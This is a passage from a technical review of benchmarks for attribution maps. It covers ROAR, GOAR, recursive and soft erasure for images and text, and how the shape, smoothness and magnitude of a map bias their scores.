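Hooker and colleagues' strongest results suggest that ROAR can distinguish between maps. Besides SmoothGrad-Squared, they tested VarGrad, which adds noise to an image several times and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies. When they erased the half of the pixels that VarGrad ranked highest, accuracy on ImageNet after retraining was 39.2%, compared with 71.0% for the input gradient and 69.1% for random erasure. Erasing 90% of the pixels by VarGrad's ranking reduced accuracy to 10.4%.

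An ImageNet photograph at the network's usual input size has about 50,000 pixels, so roughly 25,000 were still intact when VarGrad-guided erasure had lowered accuracy by some 30 points more than random erasure. Those pixels could not replace the information that had been erased. Intact pixels can hide an accuracy drop only if they can replace that information, and a large number of them does not guarantee this.

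Squaring explains only a small part of the improvement. The basic methods barely beat random after squaring, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat it by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two appeared to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods spread their erasures more widely. They did not know why and left the question to future work.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, found a similar contrast between versions of their own method. For each image, they switched off the parts of a network that contributed least to its prediction, then computed the gradient of what remained. One version produces fine, grainy maps. Another computes the scores at an intermediate layer and enlarges them to the size of the image, which makes the maps smooth. In ROAR tests on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap,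 the smooth version did better than Grad-CAM, but the grainy one did not. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that a grainy mask covers a feature incompletely, so the retrained network can still detect the parts left uncovered.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song and colleagues isolated the effect of shape by running ROAR with two kinds of random erasure, neither of which uses a model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. They used CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

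| Share erased | Scattered pixels | One block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

In each row, both columns have the same number of intact pixels. With 90% of pixels erased, accuracy is nearly twelve times as high when the intact pixels are scattered as when they lie outside an erased block. The number of intact pixels alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier can do.

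A rough calculation, not taken from Song and colleagues, shows how much the gaps left by random erasure and block erasure differ. If 90% of pixels are erased at random, the chance that all 25 pixels in a five-by-five square are erased is 7%, so 93% of positions have an intact pixel at most two pixels away in each direction. In an image 224 pixels wide, a square block covering 90% of the area is about 212 pixels wide, and the pixel at its centre is more than 100 pixels from the nearest intact one. Adjacent pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the scattered intact pixels amount to a coarse copy of the whole picture, including the area that a block would erase completely.

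Four pixels are enough to show the same effect in the Gaussian set-up used earlier. Suppose they form two pairs, with identical pixels within each pair and independent noise between pairs. Every pixel has class means of ±1 and noise variance 1. With all four intact, the best possible accuracy is 92.1%. Erasing two pixels leaves this accuracy unchanged if they come from different pairs, but lowers it to 84.1% if they come from the same pair.

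The block experiment also changes where the intact pixels are. A rectangle that covers 90% of an image must cover its centre, so the intact pixels are near the edges, where a bird photograph usually shows background. Some of the 57-point difference at 90% must therefore come from location rather than the block's solid shape. Location matters less at 10%, where a block can fall anywhere, yet erasing a block still lowers accuracy by about ten points more than erasing scattered pixels.

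The contrast also helps explain why SmoothGrad-Squared scores low on the keep test. If its top-ranked pixels form a compact region, keeping only those pixels preserves just one part of the object. A random 10% of the pixels preserves a coarse version of the entire scene, which is about equally useful on ImageNet. Compact selections do better under ROAR because it erases the selected pixels, whereas the keep test retains them and so favours scattered selections.

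### The bias towards blurry maps

If solid erasures lower accuracy more than scattered ones, blurring a map should improve its ROAR score. Blurring brings neighbouring scores closer together, so the top-ranked pixels form larger patches. Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They either applied a mild Gaussian blur to each map or replaced every score with the highest one in the surrounding three-by-three square. They then ran ROAR as usual, erasing 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels.

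Three datasets, nine maps and three shares gave 81 comparisons. The Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them, and the maximum filter in 74. Under ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels does not remove the bias. These counts cover only the direction of each difference, and some differences were small. The comparisons also overlap, because each map appears at three shares. Most of the maps used squared scores, so negative scores cannot be the main cause of the improvements.

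Neither filter has access to the image or the model, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model to a map. The score can still improve, as in Song and colleagues' two-pixel example described earlier. Replacing both maps with a constant one, which contains no information about the model, lowers average accuracy from 75% to 50%. One pixel is left intact in either case, but with the constant map it is always the useless one.

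The two-pixel example is too small to involve shape, but it explains why shape can matter. ROAR's score depends on how much class information the surviving pixels contain. In a photograph, changing the map so that scattered erasures merge into patches can reduce that information without making the map a better description of the model.

Some improvements from blurring may be real. Suppose each pixel's score is the true importance of its region plus random noise. Averaging neighbouring scores cancels some of the noise, so the blurred map can be a better guide to the important regions even though it contains less information overall. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information in a map but not the accuracy of its ranking. The comparison of scattered pixels with blocks is stronger evidence of bias, because neither mask contains any information about a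 model and their scores still differ greatly.

Song and colleagues also compared the methods without any added blur. They measured each mask's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is low for smooth masks. Smoother masks had better ROAR scores, and a linear fit to total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods in each combination of dataset and share. This correlation covers only a few methods, and some smooth maps may be good for other reasons. The filters did not consistently help Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already coarse.

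Song and colleagues advise researchers to report total variation alongside ROAR scores. A random control with the same smoothness would be a further safeguard. On CUB-200 with half the pixels erased, a map must bring accuracy below 71.0% to beat scattered random pixels, but below 28.2% to beat a random block. Hooker and colleagues compared SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad with scattered random pixels and an edge detector, not with random patches of similar shape. Their results show that whole-pixel erasure can separate maps by a wide margin, but not how much of that margin is due to what the maps capture about the model rather than the shape of the erased regions.

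## Gradual removal on real images and tables

Park and colleagues compared GOAR with ROAR and ROAD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. They used a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10 and a small network with three convolutional layers for the other two. They also compared GOAR with ROAR and Eval-X on three tables, using a simple three-layer network for each. Iris has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, Raisin has seven for each of 900 raisins from two varieties, and Wine has 13 for each of 178 wines from three grape varieties.

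The experiments use seven attribution methods, six on each dataset. The input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Gradient × Input and DeepLift are used on every dataset. DeepLift traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network's layers. The sixth method is a version of SHAP, GradSHAP for images and KernelSHAP for tables. The control uses a random vector in place of an attribution map.

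On the images, the ROAR and ROAD curves of the different methods nearly coincided, especially for the digits and the clothing, and every method did worse than the random control. GOAR's curves were further apart. The input gradient and SmoothGrad did best under GOAR on both images and tables.

The tables are a limited test. Iris has only four columns, so ROAR can take only four steps. Petal length and petal width also rise and fall together across species, so one can largely replace the other. If a fifth of the flowers are in the test set, a single flower changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Iris's 150 flowers are also very few for training GOAR's diffusion model. Park and colleagues say they used one in every experiment, but the code in their appendix sets the noise level for images 32 pixels wide, and they do not explain how they adapted it to a row of four numbers.

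### Why the whole-pixel curves tie

The sign issue probably explains the below-random scores too, because Park and colleagues describe ROAR as erasing the pixels with the highest scores. Cai and colleagues found that ranking by absolute value can put a map ahead of random erasure, so all-or-none removal alone is not enough to put a map below random. Mask leakage is less likely to be the main cause, because ROAD makes the mask harder to detect and its curves were also below random.

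Some methods can produce almost the same map, so their curves should nearly coincide under any benchmark. Many networks use only ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no bias terms (constants added at each layer), multiplying an image's brightness by a positive constant does not change the network's gradient. Integrated gradients with a black reference is then identical to Gradient × Input.

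Ordinary networks have biases, but these sometimes matter little. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set all the biases of VGG-16, a convolutional network, to zero. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the maps computed at each layer correlated above 0.95 with the originals. If Park and colleagues' small networks behave similarly, the tie between methods is partly real. Correlating the methods' maps would show how much of it is.

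### Why gradients lead under GOAR

A random control is much easier to beat under GOAR than under ROAR. Randomly erasing half the pixels removes about half of the relevant ones, but a random shift has far less effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (1,024 pixels in three colours), and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters. A random shift of length 10 typically moves the image only about 0.18 along the direction that separates two classes, while a shift of the same length along a perfectly aligned map would move it 55 times as far. Beating the random vector under GOAR therefore shows that a map has some relation to the classes, but is only weak evidence that the map is good.

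Which methods score best on GOAR also follows partly from its definition, because a small shift against the input gradient lowers the classifier's score fastest. Take a linear classifier with weights (2, 1) and an image with values (0.2, 1). A shift of length 1 against the gradient (2, 1) lowers the score by 2.24. Gradient × Input gives the map (0.4, 1), and a shift of the same length against it lowers the score by only 1.67, even though the map correctly shows how much each pixel contributes to the total. GOAR retrains its classifier, so the original classifier's response is only a guide to the result, but it is consistent with Park and colleagues' ranking.

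On the digits, four of the six methods may have another handicap. Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, DeepLift and GradSHAP all multiply by a pixel's difference from a reference value. With a black reference, every black background pixel scores zero, so subtracting the map leaves the background unchanged. The subtraction can fade or brighten an existing stroke, but it cannot add the new one needed to turn a 1 into a 7. The other two methods, the input gradient and SmoothGrad, can give background pixels non-zero scores.

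Bordt and colleagues' manifold measurements would suggest the opposite ranking, because GOAR's denoising should remove more of the input gradient than of SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The input gradient still ranked near the top, which suggests that the direction of what remained mattered more than how much was removed.

### GOAR without the diffusion step

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison without projecting the shifted images back onto the manifold. The methods became hard to tell apart, and all of them did worse than the random vector, as under ROAR and ROAD. Park and colleagues attribute this to class information that the shift adds.

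To check, they computed input gradients for the retrained classifiers. With the projection, these resembled the original classifier's gradients. Without it, they showed grid-like patterns, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognise traces of the subtracted maps. Grabska-Barwińska describes a possible source of such grids. ResNet-50 shrinks most of its internal layers by skipping positions without first taking the largest value in each neighbourhood, and this leaves fine, regular artefacts in its maps. ResNet18 skips positions in the same way.

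It makes sense that the random vector did better. If it is drawn separately for each image, it acts like ordinary noise, which slightly obscures the class and gives the new classifier nothing to learn. A real map differs systematically between classes, so the classifier can learn from it.

This ablation is the most direct evidence so far on whether gradual removal solves the problem. Without the projection, GOAR still shifts images by increasing amounts, weakens many pixels at once and retrains the classifier, but it fails in the same way as ROAR. Gradual removal along a map is therefore not enough to separate attribution methods on real images, at least when the classifier can learn the shift.

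Park and colleagues did not include the reverse test, which would erase whole pixels as in ROAR and then pass the damaged images through the same diffusion model to fill the holes with realistic content. If the methods' scores then differed, the projection would be the reason, and whole-pixel erasure would not be the cause of the original tie.

### Four changes at once

Unlike ROAR, GOAR removes information gradually, moves images along the attribution map instead of working pixel by pixel, projects the results onto the manifold, and counts errors cumulatively. Park and colleagues report what happens without the projection, but they don't report a test that changes only the strength of removal.

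The cumulative error count could also widen the gaps between methods. Suppose two methods have identical ordinary accuracy curves, with 90% accuracy at each of five strengths. If one method's classifiers misclassify the same tenth of the images every time, its cumulative accuracy stays at 90%, while the other's falls to 59% if its errors are independent from one strength to the next. Applying the cumulative count to ROAR, or ordinary accuracy to GOAR, would show how much of the difference in spread comes from the count.

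An experiment that isolated gradual removal would cross the strength of removal with its direction:

| | Pixel by pixel | Along the map |
|---|---|---|
| **All-or-none** | Erase the top-ranked pixels | Delete the image's whole component along the map |
| **Gradual** | Add noise to each pixel according to its score | Add noise along the map, in increasing amounts |

Noise is better than fading for the gradual tests because a retrained classifier can undo fading. It is also better than GOAR's shift, because the shift depends on the sign of the map and would introduce another difference between the tests.

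The earlier two-pixel example, with class means of ±(1, 2) and a noise variance of 0.3, suggests what to expect. Deleting the component along the map (1, 2) leaves means of zero. Deleting the component along (2, 1) leaves means of ±(−0.6, 1.2), which still separate the classes well. The table gives the best accuracy a retrained classifier can reach in each of the four tests. Both gradual tests add a total noise variance of 30. None of these calculations comes from Park and colleagues.

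| Test | Map (1, 2) | Map (2, 1) | Approximate gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none, pixel by pixel | 96.6% | 100.0% | 3 |
| Gradual, pixel by pixel | 70.6% | 74.6% | 4 |
| All-or-none, along the map | 50.0% | 99.3% | 49 |
| Gradual, along the map | 65.8% | 99.3% | 34 |

The direction of removal accounts for nearly all of the gap here. Switching from all-or-none to gradual removal widens the gap by less than a point for pixels and narrows it for the map's direction. With a noise variance of 0.03, erasing whole pixels gives almost no gap, but all-or-none deletion along the map still gives 50% for one map and 100% for the other. This agrees with Park and colleagues' example of rotated axes.

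The example exaggerates the importance of direction, because the map (2, 1) makes the same error on every image, which hurts it more than varying errors would. The example also has only two pixels and no manifold, so only an experiment on real images can show how much each change contributes there.

Such an experiment would need the same projection, error count and maps in all four tests. Deleting one component gives only a single accuracy value. To get a curve, researchers could describe each image as a sum of fixed patterns, rank the patterns by their weight in the map, and delete more of them at each step. This method suits input gradients, which rotate along with the axes, better than integrated gradients.

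With six methods and a random control, five strengths and five training runs each, the four tests would require training 700 networks. This would be practical with Park and colleagues' small MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, projecting the 140 altered datasets would take seven to nine hours at the speed they report, before any training. The experiment should also include attribution maps degraded by known amounts of noise, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, because a wide spread between methods isn't useful if the test ranks them in the wrong order.

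### Criticism and lack of replication

No independent replication of GOAR has turned up, although one may exist. Cai and colleagues briefly criticise GOAR, arguing that removing features with a generative model "loses precise control over the manipulation process" and makes the evaluation less transparent. A diffusion model may change parts of an image that the attribution map did not mark, and there is then no simple record of what the benchmark removed.

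Their other objection applies to both ROAD and GOAR. Many attribution methods measure a pixel's contribution relative to a reference value, such as black, so a benchmark that removes the pixel in some other way tests something different from what the method measured. This objection is reasonable for GOAR's treatment of integrated gradients, but weaker for the input gradient, which has no reference.

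Cai and colleagues did not test GOAR, but their results on CIFAR-10 conflict with its ranking. In their keep test, integrated gradients ranked first and the input gradient last of three methods, whereas GOAR favours the input gradient and SmoothGrad. Neither ranking refutes the other, because the networks differ and no correct map exists for these images.

### Erasing pixels until the decision changes

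Tests that keep the original classifier should have different problems, because it usually cannot make use of the intact pixels in a damaged image.

Grabska-Barwińska removes pixels from an ImageNet photograph in the order given by a map until the network changes its answer. The score is the share of the image's signal removed by then,

e = 1 − ‖x′‖/‖x‖,

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. In the four-pixel example from the start, ‖x‖ is 1.10. Integrated gradients flips the label after two erasures, when ‖x′‖ is 0.22, so e is 80%. When the most important pixels go first, a good map should give a low score. When the least important go first, it should give a high one.

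When removal started with the most important pixels, taking away about 4% of the signal changed the network's decision, whichever map was used to rank the pixels. This held even for plain gradients and for FullGrad, a method that adds up contributions from all the network's layers. When removal started with the least important pixels, it took 20% to 40% of the signal to change the decision, and the amount varied more between maps.

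A signal loss of 4% means that about 8% of the total squared pixel values are gone, since 0.96² is 0.92. If the erased pixels are as bright as average and become zero, that is about 3,900 of the 50,176 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. More than nine-tenths of the pixels are still intact when the network changes its prediction. The maps therefore tie for almost the opposite reason to the one Park and colleagues give. The network was not trained on this kind of damage, which disrupts it so quickly that the intact pixels cannot keep its prediction stable.

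Grabska-Barwińska separates the maps by adding a control, repeating the test with maps that the same method produced for other images. These shuffled maps have the same typical smoothness and range of values as the real one but are unrelated to the picture. The difference between the two scores measures how much the map's content matters, apart from the damage any such mask would do. This is close to the smoothness-matched control that Hooker and colleagues' results lacked.

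For maps averaged over VGG-16's layers, the real map needed to remove 8 percentage points less signal than a shuffled one to change the decision when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, it could remove 15 points more before the decision changed. The 4% score alone doesn't show these differences, because some maps do more damage than others when shuffled. A shuffled smooth map leaves the decision unchanged for longer than a shuffled grainy one, so reaching 4% with a smooth map is stronger evidence about the map's content.

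With this control, both orders of removal gave consistent results. On ResNet-50, maps from the top layers could remove about 10 points more unimportant signal than shuffled maps, while the input gradient could remove about 2 points more. Grabska-Barwińska obtained these differences by erasing whole pixels. The share of signal removed can take almost any value, but only because the number and brightness of the erased pixels vary.

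### Changing every pixel by one brightness level

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid erasing pixels. Instead, they change every value in an image by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, whichever makes the classifier more wrong. The image looks the same to a person, but the classifier usually changes its answer. They then restore the original pixels, starting with those the map scores highest, and record the classifier's probability for the original class as they go. A good map should bring the probability back quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

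These changes are tiny, but they are still all-or-none. If δ is the full set of changes and R is a mask with a 1 for every pixel already restored, the image at any step is

x + (1 − R) ⊙ δ.

Each pixel has either its whole change or none of it, and the map determines only the order, as in ROAR. A gradual version would undo part of the change at many pixels at once, by amounts that depend on the map. That is impossible at this strength if brightness levels must be whole numbers, because no whole number lies between the changed value and the original.

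Nieradzik and colleagues point out that ordinary deletion is an extreme case of their scheme, with a change large enough to turn every pixel black. Their test makes the change much smaller but switches it on or off in the same way as deletion.

They compared 16 maps on 15 combinations of dataset and network, using five convolutional networks for each of ImageNet, photographs of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays. Random scores and an edge detector served as controls and are counted among the 16 maps. The table gives average scores for some of the maps under this test and two others, blurred insertion and deletion. Blurred insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels. Deletion turns pixels black, so a lower score is better.

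| Map | One-level changes | Blurred insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Input gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random scores | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

ReciproCAM, like Grad-CAM, makes coarse maps from a network's internal layers. Under deletion, random scores beat Grad-CAM. With one-level changes, random scores came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. With blurred insertion, each came in its expected place in 12 of the 15. One-level changes also made the classifier's response much less erratic: the probability rose or stayed level in 97% of the steps, compared with 65% for blurred insertion.

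These results show that whole-pixel switching can reliably separate real maps from controls when the classifier is not retrained and the changes are small. They are weaker evidence for the order among the real maps, because the test favors maps that rank pixels by gradient size. For a very small change, each pixel's effect on the classifier's output is proportional to the size of its gradient. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 3, 1 and 0.5 and brightness values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Restoring the first pixel, which has the largest gradient, recovers two-thirds of the lost output. Gradient × Input ranks the second pixel highest, and restoring it recovers only 22%.

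The test's design therefore makes ranking pixels by gradient size close to ideal, and the two gradient methods took the top two places. This bias can also make the test look consistent, because a test that favors gradients on every network would produce similar rankings even if gradients were poor explanations. Nieradzik and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across the 15 combinations using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Their test averaged 0.466, against 0.432 for blurred insertion and 0.236 for deletion.

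The input gradient ranks second of the 14 real maps with one-level changes and last with blurred insertion. Both tests keep the classifier fixed and restore whole pixels in the same order, but they start from different altered images. The kind of change can thus move a method from near the top of the ranking to the bottom, even without gradual removal.

A similar reversal appears between laboratories. Cai and colleagues ran removal and keep tests on ImageNet, retraining only the network's last layer, and scored each map by the area between the two accuracy curves. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.5, SmoothGrad 9.6 and the input gradient 2.8. Nieradzik and colleagues tested the same type of network among others, and found SmoothGrad and the input gradient best on ImageNet as a whole. GOAR ranks those two methods highly, which fits the same pattern, since it also moves images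 along a direction close to the gradient.

Nieradzik and colleagues varied the strength of the change, but only to see how it affected the shape of the curves. Larger changes made the probability fluctuate more, much as it does under deletion. They did not report how the ranking of the methods changed with strength. Those results would show at what strength the ranking shifts from the one obtained with small changes to the one obtained with erasure, although each pixel would still change in a single step.

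## Gradual and repeated erasure in text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector of numbers. Language researchers erase whole tokens, much as image researchers erase whole pixels, and usually measure the effect with two scores from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for its original answer falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how much that probability falls when only those tokens are kept, so a small fall is good.

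Redundancy is at least as common in text as in images. Suppose a map ranks "great" and "movie" highest in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Erasing both words leaves the second sentence intact, so the review is still clearly positive. Language researchers have tried two remedies: recomputing the map after each erasure, and erasing part of every token at once.

### Recomputing the map after each erasure

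Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, proposed Recursive ROAR, which works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute a map for every text.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token, which keeps the text's length the same.
3. Retrain the model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute new maps from the retrained model and mask another 10%, leaving the earlier masks in place.
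5. Repeat until no tokens are left.

Ordinary ROAR uses the original model's map to choose every erasure. If that model relied only on "great", an accurate map would give "liked" a low score, and ROAR would erase "liked" late. Under Recursive ROAR, the retrained model has to use "liked" once "great" is erased, so an accurate new map should rank "liked" first.

Recursion also helps in the earlier three-pixel example, where the classifier used only pixel 1 and its perfectly accurate map, (1, 0, 0), could need three removals before accuracy fell. The retrained classifier now uses pixel 2, the new map is (0, 1, 0), and accuracy falls after two removals. However, the maps (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) still tie. Recursive ROAR handles redundancy that the map doesn't show, but it still erases all or none of each token.

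Madsen and colleagues checked the method on Hooker and colleagues' 16-value dataset, using a linear model's weights as the map. Recursive ROAR matched the curve for the true ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse, probably because the linear model also gives weight to uninformative values, which it uses to cancel the shared disturbance. A weakly informative value can therefore rank below an uninformative one at first. As other informative values disappear, the model has less disturbance to cancel, and the weak value moves up the new ranking.

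### Results on eight datasets

The main experiment used eight datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital records. In SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The three bAbI tasks pair artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three sentences of the story to answer. Madsen and colleagues tested two models, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network called a BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's attention weights set how much each token contributes to its summary of the text, and they can serve as a map.

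They summarise each curve with a score called RACU, which is the area between the random-masking curve and the map's curve, divided by the area between the random-masking curve and the performance at 100% masking. A map scores 0% if it is no better than random, and about 100% if its first erasure removes all the useful information. The table gives RACU percentages for four of the datasets.

| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Integrated gradients |
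|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, BiLSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Diabetes, RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3, BiLSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method is best across all datasets and models. Integrated gradients ranks first on IMDB and last on bAbI-3 with both models, but on SNLI it moves from last to first when the model changes. Some scores are very uncertain; for example, the 95% interval for integrated gradients on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa runs from about −77 to −10. Still, many of the gaps between methods are wide, even though every erasure removed whole tokens.

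The effect of recursion was clearest on Diabetes, whose records average about 2,200 tokens and repeat a lot of information. With both models, the gradient and Gradient × Input beat random masking only under Recursive ROAR, so their maps would have looked uninformative under ordinary ROAR.

### How many tokens to remove at a time

Recursive erasure works best when it removes one token per round. Suppose 10 of 100 tokens are copies of the same clue and the model relies on one copy at a time. Removing single tokens would eliminate all ten copies in ten rounds and leave the other 90 tokens. Removing ten tokens per round could, at worst, take one copy and nine irrelevant tokens each time, so the last copy would remain until the final round removed the rest of the text.

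Retraining the model after masking each token takes too much computation for long texts, so Madsen and colleagues did it only for the first ten tokens. On bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, masking 10% of the tokens (about 30) in one step using the gradient method left performance at 65%, while masking ten tokens one at a time left it at 30%. On Diabetes with integrated gradients, performance was 65% after masking about 51 tokens in one step and 55% after masking ten one at a time.

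They conclude that the step size affects the numbers but not their main findings, including that the best method depends on the task and the model. However, the order of the methods can change. With the BiLSTM and 10% steps, integrated gradients had the highest RACU on IMDB and the lowest on all three bAbI tasks. With single removals, it was the worst method on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The two comparisons cover different parts of the curve, since ten tokens are only about 5% of an average IMDB review.

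Recursion reduces mask leakage but does not eliminate it. If the benchmark masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. A good new map would mark the remaining uses, and the next round would mask them. But on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, performance still rose slightly at 60% masking, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to leakage.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, keep the recursion but drop the retraining. They fine-tune RoBERTa once, masking a random 0% to 100% of the tokens in half of the training examples. This exposes the model to many more nearly empty inputs than Eval-X's coin flips would. The benchmark scores the same model that produces the maps. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients ranked last of three methods under Recursive ROAR, with a RACU of 42.0%, but first under the new benchmark, with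 98.3%. The comparison is imperfect, because the two studies trained RoBERTa differently and only Recursive ROAR suffers from leakage through retraining.

### Erasing part of each token

The second remedy weakens all the tokens together. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) replaced "hard" erasure of whole tokens with "soft" erasure of parts of their vectors. For a token with vector x and a score a between 0 and 1, the altered vector is

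x′ = x ⊙ e,

where each element of e is randomly either 1 or 0. For soft comprehensiveness, the chance of a 1 is 1 − a, so an important token loses most of its vector. For soft sufficiency the chance is a, so an important token keeps most of it.

Let p(X) be the model's probability for its original answer given the full text X, p(X′) its probability after soft erasure, and D the fall in probability when every vector is zero. If D is positive, the normalised scores are

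Soft-NC = max(0, p(X) − p(X′)) / D for comprehensiveness, and

Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(X) − p(X′)) / D for sufficiency.

Higher scores are better for both. If the full text gives a probability of 0.9, zeroing everything gives 0.5, and soft removal of the important tokens gives 0.6, then Soft-NC is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 0.75.

Zhao and Aletras illustrate the advantage with two toy maps that rank "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens, but in opposite orders. Hard erasure of the top two gives both maps the same score. If a map scores "like" 0.9 and "movie" 0.6, soft comprehensiveness removes about 90% of the vector for "like" and 60% for "movie". Swapping the scores swaps these percentages, so the results can differ. Hard erasure of only the top token would also separate the maps, which is why researchers usually average hard scores over several lengths.

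Soft erasure is gradual for a token but still all-or-none for each element of its vector. BERT, one of the models in the study, uses vectors of 768 numbers, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 77 of them intact. In principle, 77 exact values are more than enough to identify a word, and a retrained model might learn to identify words this way. The soft scores don't involve retraining, so the intact elements help only if the original model can use the damaged vector.

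Zhao and Aletras also tried adding Gaussian noise, as in the earlier calculation for pixels, and varying how much attention the model could pay to each token. Randomly masking elements worked better in these early tests. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the other two methods may have done worse because they are sensitive to settings such as the amount of noise.

### How much soft erasure improves the scores

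The comparison of hard and soft erasure uses diagnosticity, a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Diagnosticity is the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two maps higher. Since nobody knows which real map is most faithful, the test pairs a map from an attribution method with a random one and counts how often the real map scores higher. The table gives averages over five attribution methods on film reviews (SST), medical abstracts (Evidence Inference), news articles (AG) and reading comprehension (MultiRC).

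| Score | SST | Evidence Inference | AG | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure raises both averages by more than 0.11. But a coin flip would average 0.5, so soft comprehensiveness is only slightly better than chance and soft sufficiency is slightly worse. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the shortfall. Some of the real maps may also have been no better than random ones, in which case no score could do well on this test.

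### Maps that remove or keep more

Another weakness of soft scores is that the attribution scores determine how much of the text the test removes, as well as which parts. A map that gives every token a score of 1 doesn't show which tokens matter. But soft comprehensiveness would remove the whole text and soft sufficiency would keep all of it, so the map would get a perfect 1 on both.

One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. On a news article about softball, integrated gradients gave the tokens nearly equal scores, and its hard comprehensiveness was 0.186, against 0.194 for a random map. Its soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and its soft sufficiency was 0.962, against 0.003 and 0.315 for the random map. Zhao and Aletras present this as an advantage of using the full set of scores. But if the token scores were all close to 1, the soft results would mostly reflect how much of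 the text the test removed or kept.

Researchers had found the same loophole in images. Average Drop measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when an image is multiplied by its map. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) describes a fake map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel and gets an almost ideal Average Drop. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map of all ones gets the best possible result, and describes a combined score, ADCC, that also penalises a map for marking too much of the image.

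Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much this matters for soft scores. They calculated how many words each map would keep on average under soft sufficiency, using IMDB reviews and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing scores each token by how much the model changes when the token's vector becomes zero.

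| Map | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient × Input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores rank second on soft sufficiency (Soft-NS), ahead of six attribution methods. Across the eight maps, the number of words kept and Soft-NS have a correlation of 0.86.

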